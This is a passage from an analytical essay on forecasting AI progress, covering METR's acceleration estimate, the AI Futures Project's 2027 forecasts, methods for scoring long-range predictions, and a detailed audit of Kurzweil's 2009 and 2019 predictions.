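The elasticity, σ, matters even more. If σ were 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double research effort, so AI labour alone could hardly have tripled the pace of software. Either AI researchers can partly replace experiments, or something other than AI caused much of the speed-up. METR's finding is some evidence for the more explosive view of bottlenecks, but only to the extent that its 80% figure is right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

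Cotra's assumptions also don't guarantee an explosion. If σ is 1, the weights are equal and compute stays fixed, Whitfill and Wu's condition is that r must exceed 2. Threefold software progress a year implies an r of about 1, well below that threshold, and tenfold progress implies about 2.1, just above it. More chips would help, but part of the acceleration would then come from growth in compute. An explosion also needs the pace to keep rising, because a pace that doubles once and stays there only gives a steeper straight line. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's public scores have followed a roughly straight line since the change in late 2025.

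### How 1.7 became 2027

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather work with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

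They start from an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, which means AI's own contribution makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They get this number by adding 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to a baseline of 1. They then use several methods to estimate a date from it.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent rate of progress continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
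| Staff reports | Self-reported gains in labour keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Gain per index point | Each point of capability helps research more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software alone can produce a singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Simulated histories with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

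Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Lifland and colleagues estimate how good today's models are at it and extend the recent trend in a straight line until it reaches the level they require. This method has no feedback loop, so the 2027 dates depend mainly on the beliefs that progress has doubled in speed and that the remaining gap is small, rather than on an intelligence explosion. Doubts about compute bottlenecks affect forecasts of what happens after a superhuman researcher arrives more than forecasts of the arrival itself.

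The AI Futures Model includes the loop by simulating how automation speeds up research. The team runs the simulation many times with different settings, and for the November forecast they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 at that date. The median date in those runs is February 2027. It is earlier than the straight-line date partly because of further automation and partly because the selected runs usually start with better research taste, typically that of a median human researcher. When the team also required a speedup factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later.

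Selecting runs this way is reasonable if the model is right and only its settings are uncertain. But three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version. When something that unlikely happens, the model itself may be wrong, in which case the selected runs aren't a good guide to the next year. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

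The close agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Most of them rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's staff or Anthropic's automation graph, so those methods would all be wrong if Anthropic's recent progress had some other cause. The result falls from 1.7 to 1.3 if the calculation uses METR's acceleration figure for all developers (1.4) and still attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz mentions that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so 1.3 would have given forecasters little reason to change their dates.

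Earlier, in February 2026, Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and forecast that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. This is five years later than the AI Futures Model's date for a superhuman researcher. The two events are not quite the same, but the difference in dates comes largely from what the forecasters believed about the present.

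## How to score a long-range forecast

Nobody can check yet whether AI will take over AI research in 2027 or in 2032. The best guide to how far anyone should trust such dates is how earlier forecasts turned out, but the answer depends heavily on who counts and how. Suppose a futurist wrote this in 2000:

> By 2020, affordable robots will be widespread in homes, where they will clean the floors, cook the meals and look after the elderly.

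Suppose also that in 2020 robot vacuum cleaners are cheap and 15% of homes have one, while robots that cook or look after people are still experimental. A fair scorer could give this prediction anything from 0% to 60%.

### From a sentence to a percentage

Scoring starts with collecting everything the futurist predicted, because people remember hits and forget misses. Someone who got 30 out of 100 predictions right can publish an accurate list of 30 successes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few selected examples, with believers listing forecasts that came true and doubters listing ones that failed badly.

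The choice of forecaster can introduce the same bias. If a thousand people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right, and that is the person people hear about. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky therefore asked the consultancy Arb Research to study the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are clearly famous for more than correct predictions.

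Next, the scorer splits the text into statements that are each either true or false. This takes judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer gave a language model one newspaper article by Asimov, and the number of predictions it found varied from 6 to 17 between runs. A newer model found 12 to 17, and Arb's human readers had found 14. The table shows how splitting affects the robot prediction, and how much the result also depends on the word "widespread".

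| How the scorer splits it | "Widespread" means one home in ten | "Widespread" means most homes |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction, every clause must hold | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| One prediction for each task | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Five statements: affordable, widespread, floors, cooking, care | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| One prediction, half marks for a near miss | 50% | 50% |

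The 60% is too high, because all three hits describe the same vacuum cleaner. But the 0% in the top row doesn't account for how hard it is to get everything right at once. If the three tasks were independent and each had an even chance of being achieved, the whole sentence had only a one-in-eight chance of being right.

A forecast's score can depend on how the grader reads the word "or". The futurist Andy Hines helped write a list of 107 forecasts for 2025, including one that machines' learning would "mimic or surpass" human learning. When he graded the list in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009), he thought mimicking was on track and surpassing was not. He marked the forecast as behind schedule because he required both, although its wording required only one.

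The scorer also has to settle the criteria and the date. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test" in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that passes: "The world's population will reach 6.35 billion in 2000". A 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 fails, because it came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

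Precise wording doesn't make a forecast checkable if nobody collected the numbers. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over at 232 million in 2000. Muehlhauser reports that researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Some scorers leave out forecasts they can't judge. In *Futurist predictions*, for example, Luu found the trend-watcher John Naisbitt's forecasts too vague to score. Leaving out vague forecasts is reasonable, but it can inflate the score of a futurist who makes safe claims clearly and bold claims vaguely, because only the safe ones count.

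Many predictions are right but late. Scientific American notes that the large desert solar stations Asimov imagined were slow to arrive but are finally being built. If robot cooks, forecast in 2000 for 2020, become common in 2027, a strict scorer records a miss, while a lenient one allows a few extra years. Recording the seven-year delay on a 20-year forecast is more informative than either. But averaging the delays of only the predictions that have come true leaves out the longest delays. Lateness matters more for singularity forecasts than for some others, because many people already think human-level AI will come eventually, and the date is most of what the forecast adds.

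### Judges who disagree

Forecasters shouldn't grade their own forecasts. Hines asked more than a dozen colleagues to grade the same 107 forecasts he had graded. On a five-point scale, his average was 4.05 and theirs was 3.42. He had marked as "on track" a forecast that rich countries would cut energy use per person to 66% of its 1990 level, even though he noted that present trends would not get them there. He gave the same mark to a forecast that Antarctic icebergs would be harvested to water dry regions, because people were increasingly worried about water. Concern about this kind of bias led Stuart Armstrong to have volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions.

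Independent judges need a rule for combining their grades. According to Open Philanthropy, a researcher named Albright had eight experts separately grade 100 forecasts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet" and 5 "What?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. Seven grades of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" average 2.125, so one "Not Yet" is enough to make a forecast count as inaccurate unless another judge says "Bingo".

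High agreement between judges can also mislead. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), two language models agreed on 95% of verdicts about one set of forecasts. Most of the candidates were misses, so the models would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

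Kappa was 0.54, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement. Replacing one judge with the other raised the main score for the same forecasts from 76% to 82%, though technical failures may explain part of the increase.

The score for a set of forecasts can depend on who grades it and whether close forecasts count as correct. Earlier reviewers of 100 forecasts published in 1967 found about 40% correct. When Hines regraded them, he thought 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% were close, for a total of 74% if close ones count.

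### Twenty predictions about one robot

Suppose the futurist made 20 predictions about how home robots would change kitchens, care homes, furniture and so on. All of them require a cheap robot hand that can handle ordinary objects, so most will fail if nobody builds one. If somebody does, most may come true together, and 20 hits would then count as roughly one success.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent tests such a list is worth. If n predictions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, it is worth about

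n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the 20 predictions are uncorrelated, they count as 20 independent tests. They count as about seven if the correlation ρ is 0.1, about two if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. Nobody can measure ρ exactly for a futurist's predictions, but a scorer can at least group predictions that share a cause and report each group separately.

When predictions depend on one another, scoring them can also reward gambling. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster allows for both results, but one who bets everything on one candidate has about a half chance of doing brilliantly and will otherwise do terribly. If many people gamble on different outcomes, one of the gamblers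 is likely to have the best record. Similarly, someone who bases every prediction on the exponential growth of computing can get dozens right from one correct belief. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a forecaster over several separate periods, so that no single event decides all the results.

### Probabilities and calibration

Forecasters who give probabilities make finer scoring possible. The usual measure is the Brier score:

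Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If nine out of ten forecasts at 90% come true, their average score is 0.09. If only five do, the average is 0.41, and the forecaster would have scored better by forecasting 50% every time.

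A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because 20% of the favourites win when she forecast 10%. But she has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, because she has partly separated the likely winners from the unlikely ones.

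The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities, which is a weakness when judging forecasts of rare but enormous events. If a singularity arrived, a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance would score 0.98, and one who had given it 0.01%, a hundred times less, would score almost exactly 1. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score when missing a catastrophe would be the worst mistake.

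Most futurists give no probabilities, so neither score works, and that leaves only counting hits and misses. Treating every flat prediction as 100% certain would make the Brier score equal to the share of misses. A futurist who was right 70% of the time would then score 0.30, worse than someone who answered 50% to everything. That would be unfair to a writer who never claimed to be certain. Words such as "likely" don't solve the problem, because people use them for very different probabilities.

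### How hard was it?

A hit rate means little unless we also know how hard the predictions were. Anyone can get 100% by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. The one part of the robot prediction that came true was also the easiest, because Electrolux had already shown a prototype robot vacuum cleaner in the 1990s.

A baseline helps to measure how difficult a forecast was. It can be a simple extension of the trend, a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made, or a rule such as "nothing will change". Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table compares both groups' Brier scores with a suitable baseline, the score for always giving the average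 frequency of such events.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Score for the average frequency | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders, experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

On raw scores, the non-experts seem much better at forecasting nuclear weapons than borders. Measured against the baseline, they did about equally well at both. Their nuclear scores were lower (better) mainly because those events were rarer. The baseline is also hard to beat because it uses how often the events actually happened, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997.

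Futurist predictions rarely come with a good baseline. In *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, Mullins checked 435 old forecasts and found that every forecasting method beat "uninformed guesses". Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find its model of a random guess convincing. For a dated prediction, the result depends on how wide a range of years the random guess is drawn from, and no width is obviously right.

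### Forecasts that are not yet due

A median date of 2045 means an even chance that the event will happen by then. Nothing that happens in 2026 short of the event itself can settle the matter, and even a quiet 2046 would be an outcome that the forecaster had given 50%. Suppose someone in 2005 gave a singularity the same chance f every year. The chance that it happens within T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

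For the singularity to have an even chance of arriving by 2045, its annual probability f must be 1.7%, which gives only a 30% chance of arrival by 2026. The fact that it hasn't happened yet is therefore only weak evidence against the forecast.

Scoring only the forecasts that already have an answer is also a mistake, because a prediction that something will happen "by 2045" can come true before then but can't fail until then. If six of 20 such predictions have come true and the other 14 are still undecided, this method would give a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one forecasting test had answers only because they had resolved early like this. The simplest remedy is to score only the predictions whose deadlines have passed, leaving out even those that have already come true early.

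Impressions of progress before a forecast comes due are an unreliable way to score it. In 2009 Hines assessed a list of forecasts for 2025 and judged that factory-made housing was on track to become the norm and that machine learning needed a boost. Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025* (2025) reviewed an earlier version of the list and counted the housing forecast as wrong and the machine learning forecast as right.

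A better method is to check what the forecast implies for the years in between. If somebody predicts that computing power per dollar will rise a millionfold in 40 years, it has to double every two years and should be up about 32-fold after ten. If it is up only eightfold by then, it has to double every 1.8 years for the remaining 30, an acceleration the forecast did not include. Von Foerster's population formula failed this kind of test half a century before the doomsday it predicted, because population growth had fallen below the rate the formula required.

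Milestones work the same way, but only if the forecast depends on them and somebody writes them down beforehand. Otherwise, a supporter can later call any advance a milestone.

A reader can also examine a forecast's reasoning before any results come in. Vanston (2000), in *Testing the Tea Leaves*, considers it unreasonable to extend a trend for more than half the time covered by its data. Kurzweil's 2001 computing curve passes this test because he fitted it to a century of machines and extended it about 45 years. Six years of data on training compute would support only a three-year forecast. This is only a rule of thumb, and it doesn't test the threshold used to turn the curve into a date.

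### What revisions reveal

The pattern of a forecaster's revisions is also evidence of how good her forecasts are. A well-calibrated probability already includes what she expects to learn, so it should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose she gives an event 10% but thinks there is an even chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 30%. Even if her probability would otherwise fall to zero, the average is 15%, so she should say at least 15% now.

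The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to people who become much more worried about AI each time they try a new model. Their reaction makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but not if they knew they would be impressed. Likewise, if a forecaster's last five revisions all moved her date earlier, and an outsider can tell that the next one probably will too, she should have moved it already. A run of five is suggestive but not conclusive, because even if revisions of equal size were equally likely in both directions, five in a row would go the same way one time in 16.

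Dates are harder to test than probabilities. If an event has a 3.6% chance of happening each year, the median date is always about 19 years away until the event happens. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore keep pushing the date back, even though people laugh at forecasters who do this. The probability of the event by a fixed year is better to track. In this example, the chance by 2045 is 50% in 2026. A year later, it is 100% if the event has happened and 48% if it hasn't, and the probability-weighted average is still 50%.

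The test also requires the question to stay the same. Moravec's later dates were for a far cheaper computer than his first, so most of the slippage came from changing the question. Never revising a forecast is not a virtue. Kurzweil moved his hardware date both earlier and later but kept his 2029 date for human-level AI, which should have moved too unless other evidence happened to cancel out each change.

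### Can anyone validate a long-range forecast?

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, argue that long-range energy forecasts are "not validatable". They borrow a standard that justifies high confidence in a model only if what it describes is observable, keeps the same structure over time, behaves the same way when conditions outside the model vary, and provides plenty of accurate data. Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, but energy use fails the second and third because people invent new technology and change their habits. Forecasts of a singularity are even harder to validate, since a singularity is by definition a break in how progress works.

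This is a good argument against trusting a model's date just because the model fits the past. But Craig and colleagues also compare forecasts from the 1970s with American energy use in 2000, and find that nearly all were too high and that the forecasters had underestimated their uncertainty. A forecast can therefore fail their standard in advance and still be scored afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues have since scored forecasts made 25 years ahead. The nuclear experts averaged about 0.05, better than the score of about 0.10 for always giving the frequency that actually occurred. This shows that forecasting 25 years ahead isn't always hopeless, but not that anyone can foresee a singularity, because Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and on borders the experts had no advantage. If changing structure makes a confident date for a singularity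 unreasonable, it also makes it unreasonable to deny confidently that one will happen.

Craig and colleagues also point out that a warning can prove false because people acted on it. This makes warnings harder to score, but a forecaster who uses it as an excuse should have to show that the warning caused the change. Such evidence is sometimes available, since Craig and colleagues cite interviews as evidence that some energy forecasts did influence policy.

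Many futurists reject accuracy as the standard. According to American Scientist (1998), the sociologist Daniel Bell described a 1960s study of the year 2000 as an attempt to sketch "alternative futures", not to predict. Hines writes that a good forecast is "one that stimulates your thinking" and leads to action. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes a milder claim, that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than without it.

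This is fair for a set of scenarios, because a planner who describes four possible futures hasn't claimed that any of them will happen. For the same reason, nobody should later praise the planner for predicting the one that did. But Hines's clients had asked for a best guess, and he offered his results as evidence that futurists are more accurate than people think. Anyone who cites accuracy when the results are good has to accept it as a measure when they are bad. Applying the National Research Council's standard also requires working out what people would have decided without the forecast, which is usually harder than checking whether it came true. And a company that plans its research around human-level AI in 2029 needs the date to be roughly right, however much thought the forecast provokes.

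## How Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out

Kurzweil put dates on most of his predictions, which makes them easier to check than most futurists' predictions. Bill Gates once said that nobody was better at predicting the future of AI, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Early in 2010, he counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 94%. By October he had divided the same material into 147 predictions and counted 127 as correct, or 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the same forecasts, and they judged fewer than half correct.

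### Where the 86% comes from

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the 147 predictions one by one.

| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

"Essentially correct" means that a prediction had not come true by the end of 2009 but that Kurzweil expected it to within a year or two. He argued that his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. He gave the example of his $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine has to be taken for a human in conversation. If one first passed in 2033, Kurzweil would lose the money but still consider his vision of the future essentially correct.

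That's fair for judging whether he or Kapor understands AI better. It's less fair for someone who needs the date, and Kurzweil wrote that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. The category is also a new set of short-range forecasts, which anyone can now check. One of the 12 was a supercomputer that could do 20 quadrillion calculations a second, which IBM delivered in 2012. Another was that software would do the teaching while teachers mainly looked after motivation and well-being, but teachers still teach. Another was that people would generally be far from the scene of battle, but soldiers in Ukraine have spent years in trenches.

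But the "essentially correct" grade explains only a small part of the gap, because Kurzweil's score would still be 78% without it. Most of the disagreement is over predictions he graded as simply correct.

| Prediction for 2009 | His grade | What he offered as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | Correct | Music players worn on sleeves, a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets |
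| Three-dimensional chips are in common use | Correct | Stacked chips in image sensors, and a forecast that one type would have 6% of the chip market by 2015 |
| Phone calls routinely include high-resolution moving images | Correct | A one-way video service, though most American networks had no video calls |
| Computers reliably recognise their owners' faces | Correct | Some Toshiba laptops, though few people used the feature |
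| Ten years of continuous economic expansion, "despite occasional corrections" | Correct | American output fell only in 2009 |
| People typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | Essentially correct | A phone, a camera and a desktop printer, with several processors in some devices |

Most people would not call a phone in a pocket a computer embedded in clothing. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls a product "common" once it is on sale, whatever its price and however few people own it. Kurzweil also predicted continuous economic expansion, but his own figures show that real output per American fell by almost 4% between 2007 and 2009.

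Kurzweil also graded his predictions inconsistently. In one chapter he predicted that people would create most text by dictation, and he graded this partially correct. He repeated the prediction in the chapter on education and graded it wrong. In the chapter on the arts, he predicted that writers would use voice-activated word processing, and he graded this correct. The same facts applied to all three predictions, since dictation software was popular but most people typed.

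John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, examined this elastic wording in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He also thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were unoriginal. Kurzweil gets credit for predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and shopping, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. The French example is a good one, but Rennie took it from a newspaper article mainly about the failure of the same idea in the United States. Predicting that the idea would later succeed there was harder than he allows.

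### The volunteers' verdict on 2009

Armstrong began by grading ten randomly chosen predictions. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, thought Kurzweil deserved a score of 10% to 20%.

To avoid relying on a single judge, Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Malo Bourgon organised a separate group through Youtopia, a website that rewarded volunteers with points. Both groups used a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Armstrong published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

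| Judges | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |

The two groups' results differ by 12 points, so neither figure is precise, but both are far from 86%. The judges may have been too harsh on some predictions. Some judges probably hadn't heard of products that were already on sale, and a sceptic can easily mark a vague prediction false. But splitting predictions into parts sometimes helped Kurzweil. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would not change.

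Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. Armstrong thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance. When readers asked what chance would be, he said his view was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to work out a base rate.

### The 2019 predictions

Ten years later, Armstrong repeated the assessment with more judges. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) used 105 statements from the same book. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. The 34 judges gave 3,078 ratings in total, or about 91 each. Armstrong told them to ignore the pandemic, which had just begun, and not to mark a statement down for being trivial.

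| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 50% |

Only 24% of ratings were on the true side, down from 42% when Armstrong's volunteers rated the predictions for 2009, and half were a plain "false". The judges agreed moderately well. The standard deviation of the ratings for a statement averaged 0.97, where 0 would mean that everybody agreed, 1.4 that the judges spread evenly over all five grades, and 2 that half said "true" and half "false". They disagreed most, at 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that lacking a computer was rarely an issue for students, since the answer depends on which students one has in mind.

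The judges' top-rated prediction was that the human underclass would continue as an issue. The next was that privacy would remain a major problem despite near-unbreakable encryption, with databases recording practically everybody's every move. Armstrong defended both as less obvious in 1999 than they look now. The privacy prediction deserves credit, but the underclass prediction was that something would stay the same, so it is weak evidence for a theory of accelerating change.

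All the judges who rated them rejected five statements outright:

- Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes.
- A person can be fooled about whether somebody is physically present or a projection.
- A fully convincing artificial environment for the sense of touch is widely available.
- People commonly use such technology for medical examinations and sex.
- They often prefer it even when a human partner is nearby.

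All five of these predictions depend on convincing virtual reality, and the last three also need it to include touch, so they are closer to one failure than to five separate ones.

### Which kinds of prediction did better?

| Kind | Right by the date | Wrong at the date |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | A $1,000 computer performs about a trillion calculations a second (2009) | A $4,000 computer matches the brain (2019) |
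| Uses of computing | Music and films travel as files (2009); neural networks are in wide use (2019) | Displays in glasses and contact lenses are the usual way to communicate (2019); most roads have automated driving (2019) |
| Biology and nanotechnology | Researchers have begun to reverse-engineer the brain (2009) | Circuits made of carbon nanotubes are prevalent (2019); life expectancy exceeds 100 (2019) |
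| Social adoption | Distance learning is commonplace (2009) | Software does most of the teaching (2019); the vast majority of transactions involve a simulated person (2019) |

A reader who graded the 2009 list noticed the same pattern, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 that Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation had only recently become good enough, and the reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extending existing trends.

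Kurzweil's predictions about biology were far off. American life expectancy in 2019 was about 79. Medicine needs years of trials on people, and faster computers shorten only some of that work.

Predictions about social adoption fail for a different reason: people may not want what the technology allows. Schools and companies could have moved most classes and meetings online around 2010 but chose not to. In 2020, the pandemic made Kurzweil's predictions of mostly remote teaching and meetings come true almost overnight, without any new invention, and many people returned to their classrooms and offices afterwards.

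### Computing power per dollar in 2019

Kurzweil's most important prediction for 2019 can be checked without a panel of judges. He expected a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, to perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate of the human brain's speed. A timeline in the same book gives the price as $1,000.

Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 was equivalent to about $6,100 in 2019. Kurzweil had counted the peak speed of graphics cards for 2009, so the fairest check is to do the same for 2019. NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti cost about $1,200, and a buyer with $6,100 could have put four in one machine.

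| Type of arithmetic | Calculations per second, four cards | Short of the prediction by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 54 trillion | 370× |
| 16-bit, on circuits designed for neural networks | 430 trillion | 46× |

The prediction was wrong by a factor of at least 46, and at $1,000 the factor would have been four times as large. Kurzweil had been about right for 2009, when $1,000 bought roughly a trillion calculations a second. To reach his 2019 figure, computing power per dollar had to grow 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling every ten months. It grew perhaps a hundredfold, even counting calculations on shorter numbers, and the acceleration he had built into his curve did not happen.

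### Is he right but ten years early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he predicts the right developments but about ten years too early. Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would lead to very different dates.

| Made in | Predicted for | If ten years late | If it takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 1999 | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
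| 1999 | 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |
| 2005 | 2045 | 2055 | 2085 |

Some people have argued that the 2009 list was mostly correct by 2019. Even if it was, that is only weak support for either explanation. Armstrong pointed out that most of the predictions, once true, stay true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise with time whichever explanation is right. One of Armstrong's readers gave the first explanation a 15% chance and the second 25%, which leaves 60% for neither. Armstrong didn't expect any consistent delay.

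The delays are more informative. Some of the dates below are approximate because milestones such as synthetic voices sounding fully human were reached gradually.

| Prediction | Due | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with 20 quadrillion calculations a second | 2009 | 2012 |
| Portable live captions for deaf people | 2009 | About 2019 |
| Synthetic voices that sound fully human | 2009 | About 2023 |
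| Assistants that understand speech and answer questions | 2009 | About 2023 |
| Drones dominate warfare | 2009 | About 2023, in Ukraine |
| People begin to have relationships with automated companions | 2019 | About 2023 |
| Most text is dictated | 2009 | Not yet |
| Automated driving on most roads | 2019 | Not yet |
| Life expectancy over 100 | 2019 | Not yet |

The delays range from three years to more than 17, so no single correction fits all the predictions. Kurzweil dated talking assistants and automated companions ten years apart, but they arrived at about the same time because both required large language models. Each delay depended on what the prediction required, and one advance in AI was enough to fulfill several of them.

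Kurzweil derived his other dates from the trend in computing power per dollar, which looks more than ten years behind his forecast. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 came out in January 2025 at $2,000. A machine with three of them, at the same inflation-adjusted price as before, would still be about 16 times too slow on 16-bit arithmetic. To catch up by 2029, speed per dollar would have to double every year. It doubled about every four years between the earlier card and the RTX 5090, and at that rate a $4,000 computer would match the brain's computing power in about 2041. At the faster rate for data-centre chips, it would do so in about 2033.

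### What follows for 2029 and 2045

The 24% for 2019 covers predictions about contact lenses, roads and life expectancy as well as AI, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2029. Software was one of Kurzweil's better subjects, and several of his overdue predictions about it came true around the same time in the 2020s. With three years to go, the abilities of current AI systems are much better evidence about 2029 than the grades for a book from 1999.

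If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, but less for his reasoning. He expected a cheap computer to match the brain by 2019, and no such computer exists yet.

The record is more discouraging for his prediction that people will merge with machines in 2045, because that depends on biology and nanotechnology, where he has been far too optimistic. He hasn't become more cautious. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he now expects that by 2030 science will be adding more than a year to human lifespans every year. He is counting on AI to speed up medical research, which none of his predictions for 2009 or 2019 tested.

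## How other long-range technology forecasts turned out

Judging whether long-range technology forecasts are usually as unreliable as Kurzweil's requires looking at other people's forecasts. Researchers have checked hundreds of older ones. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% for a popular physicist's forecasts to 76% for a set of military ones, and much of the gap comes from what each researcher counted as correct.

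### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list, and by their average marks about 45% had come true. The experts gave the best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers, and the worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

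In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, such as aerospace, health and materials. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half were correct in each of the other fields. The 100 forecasts average only about 11 per field, so the 80% may be about nine correct forecasts out of 11.

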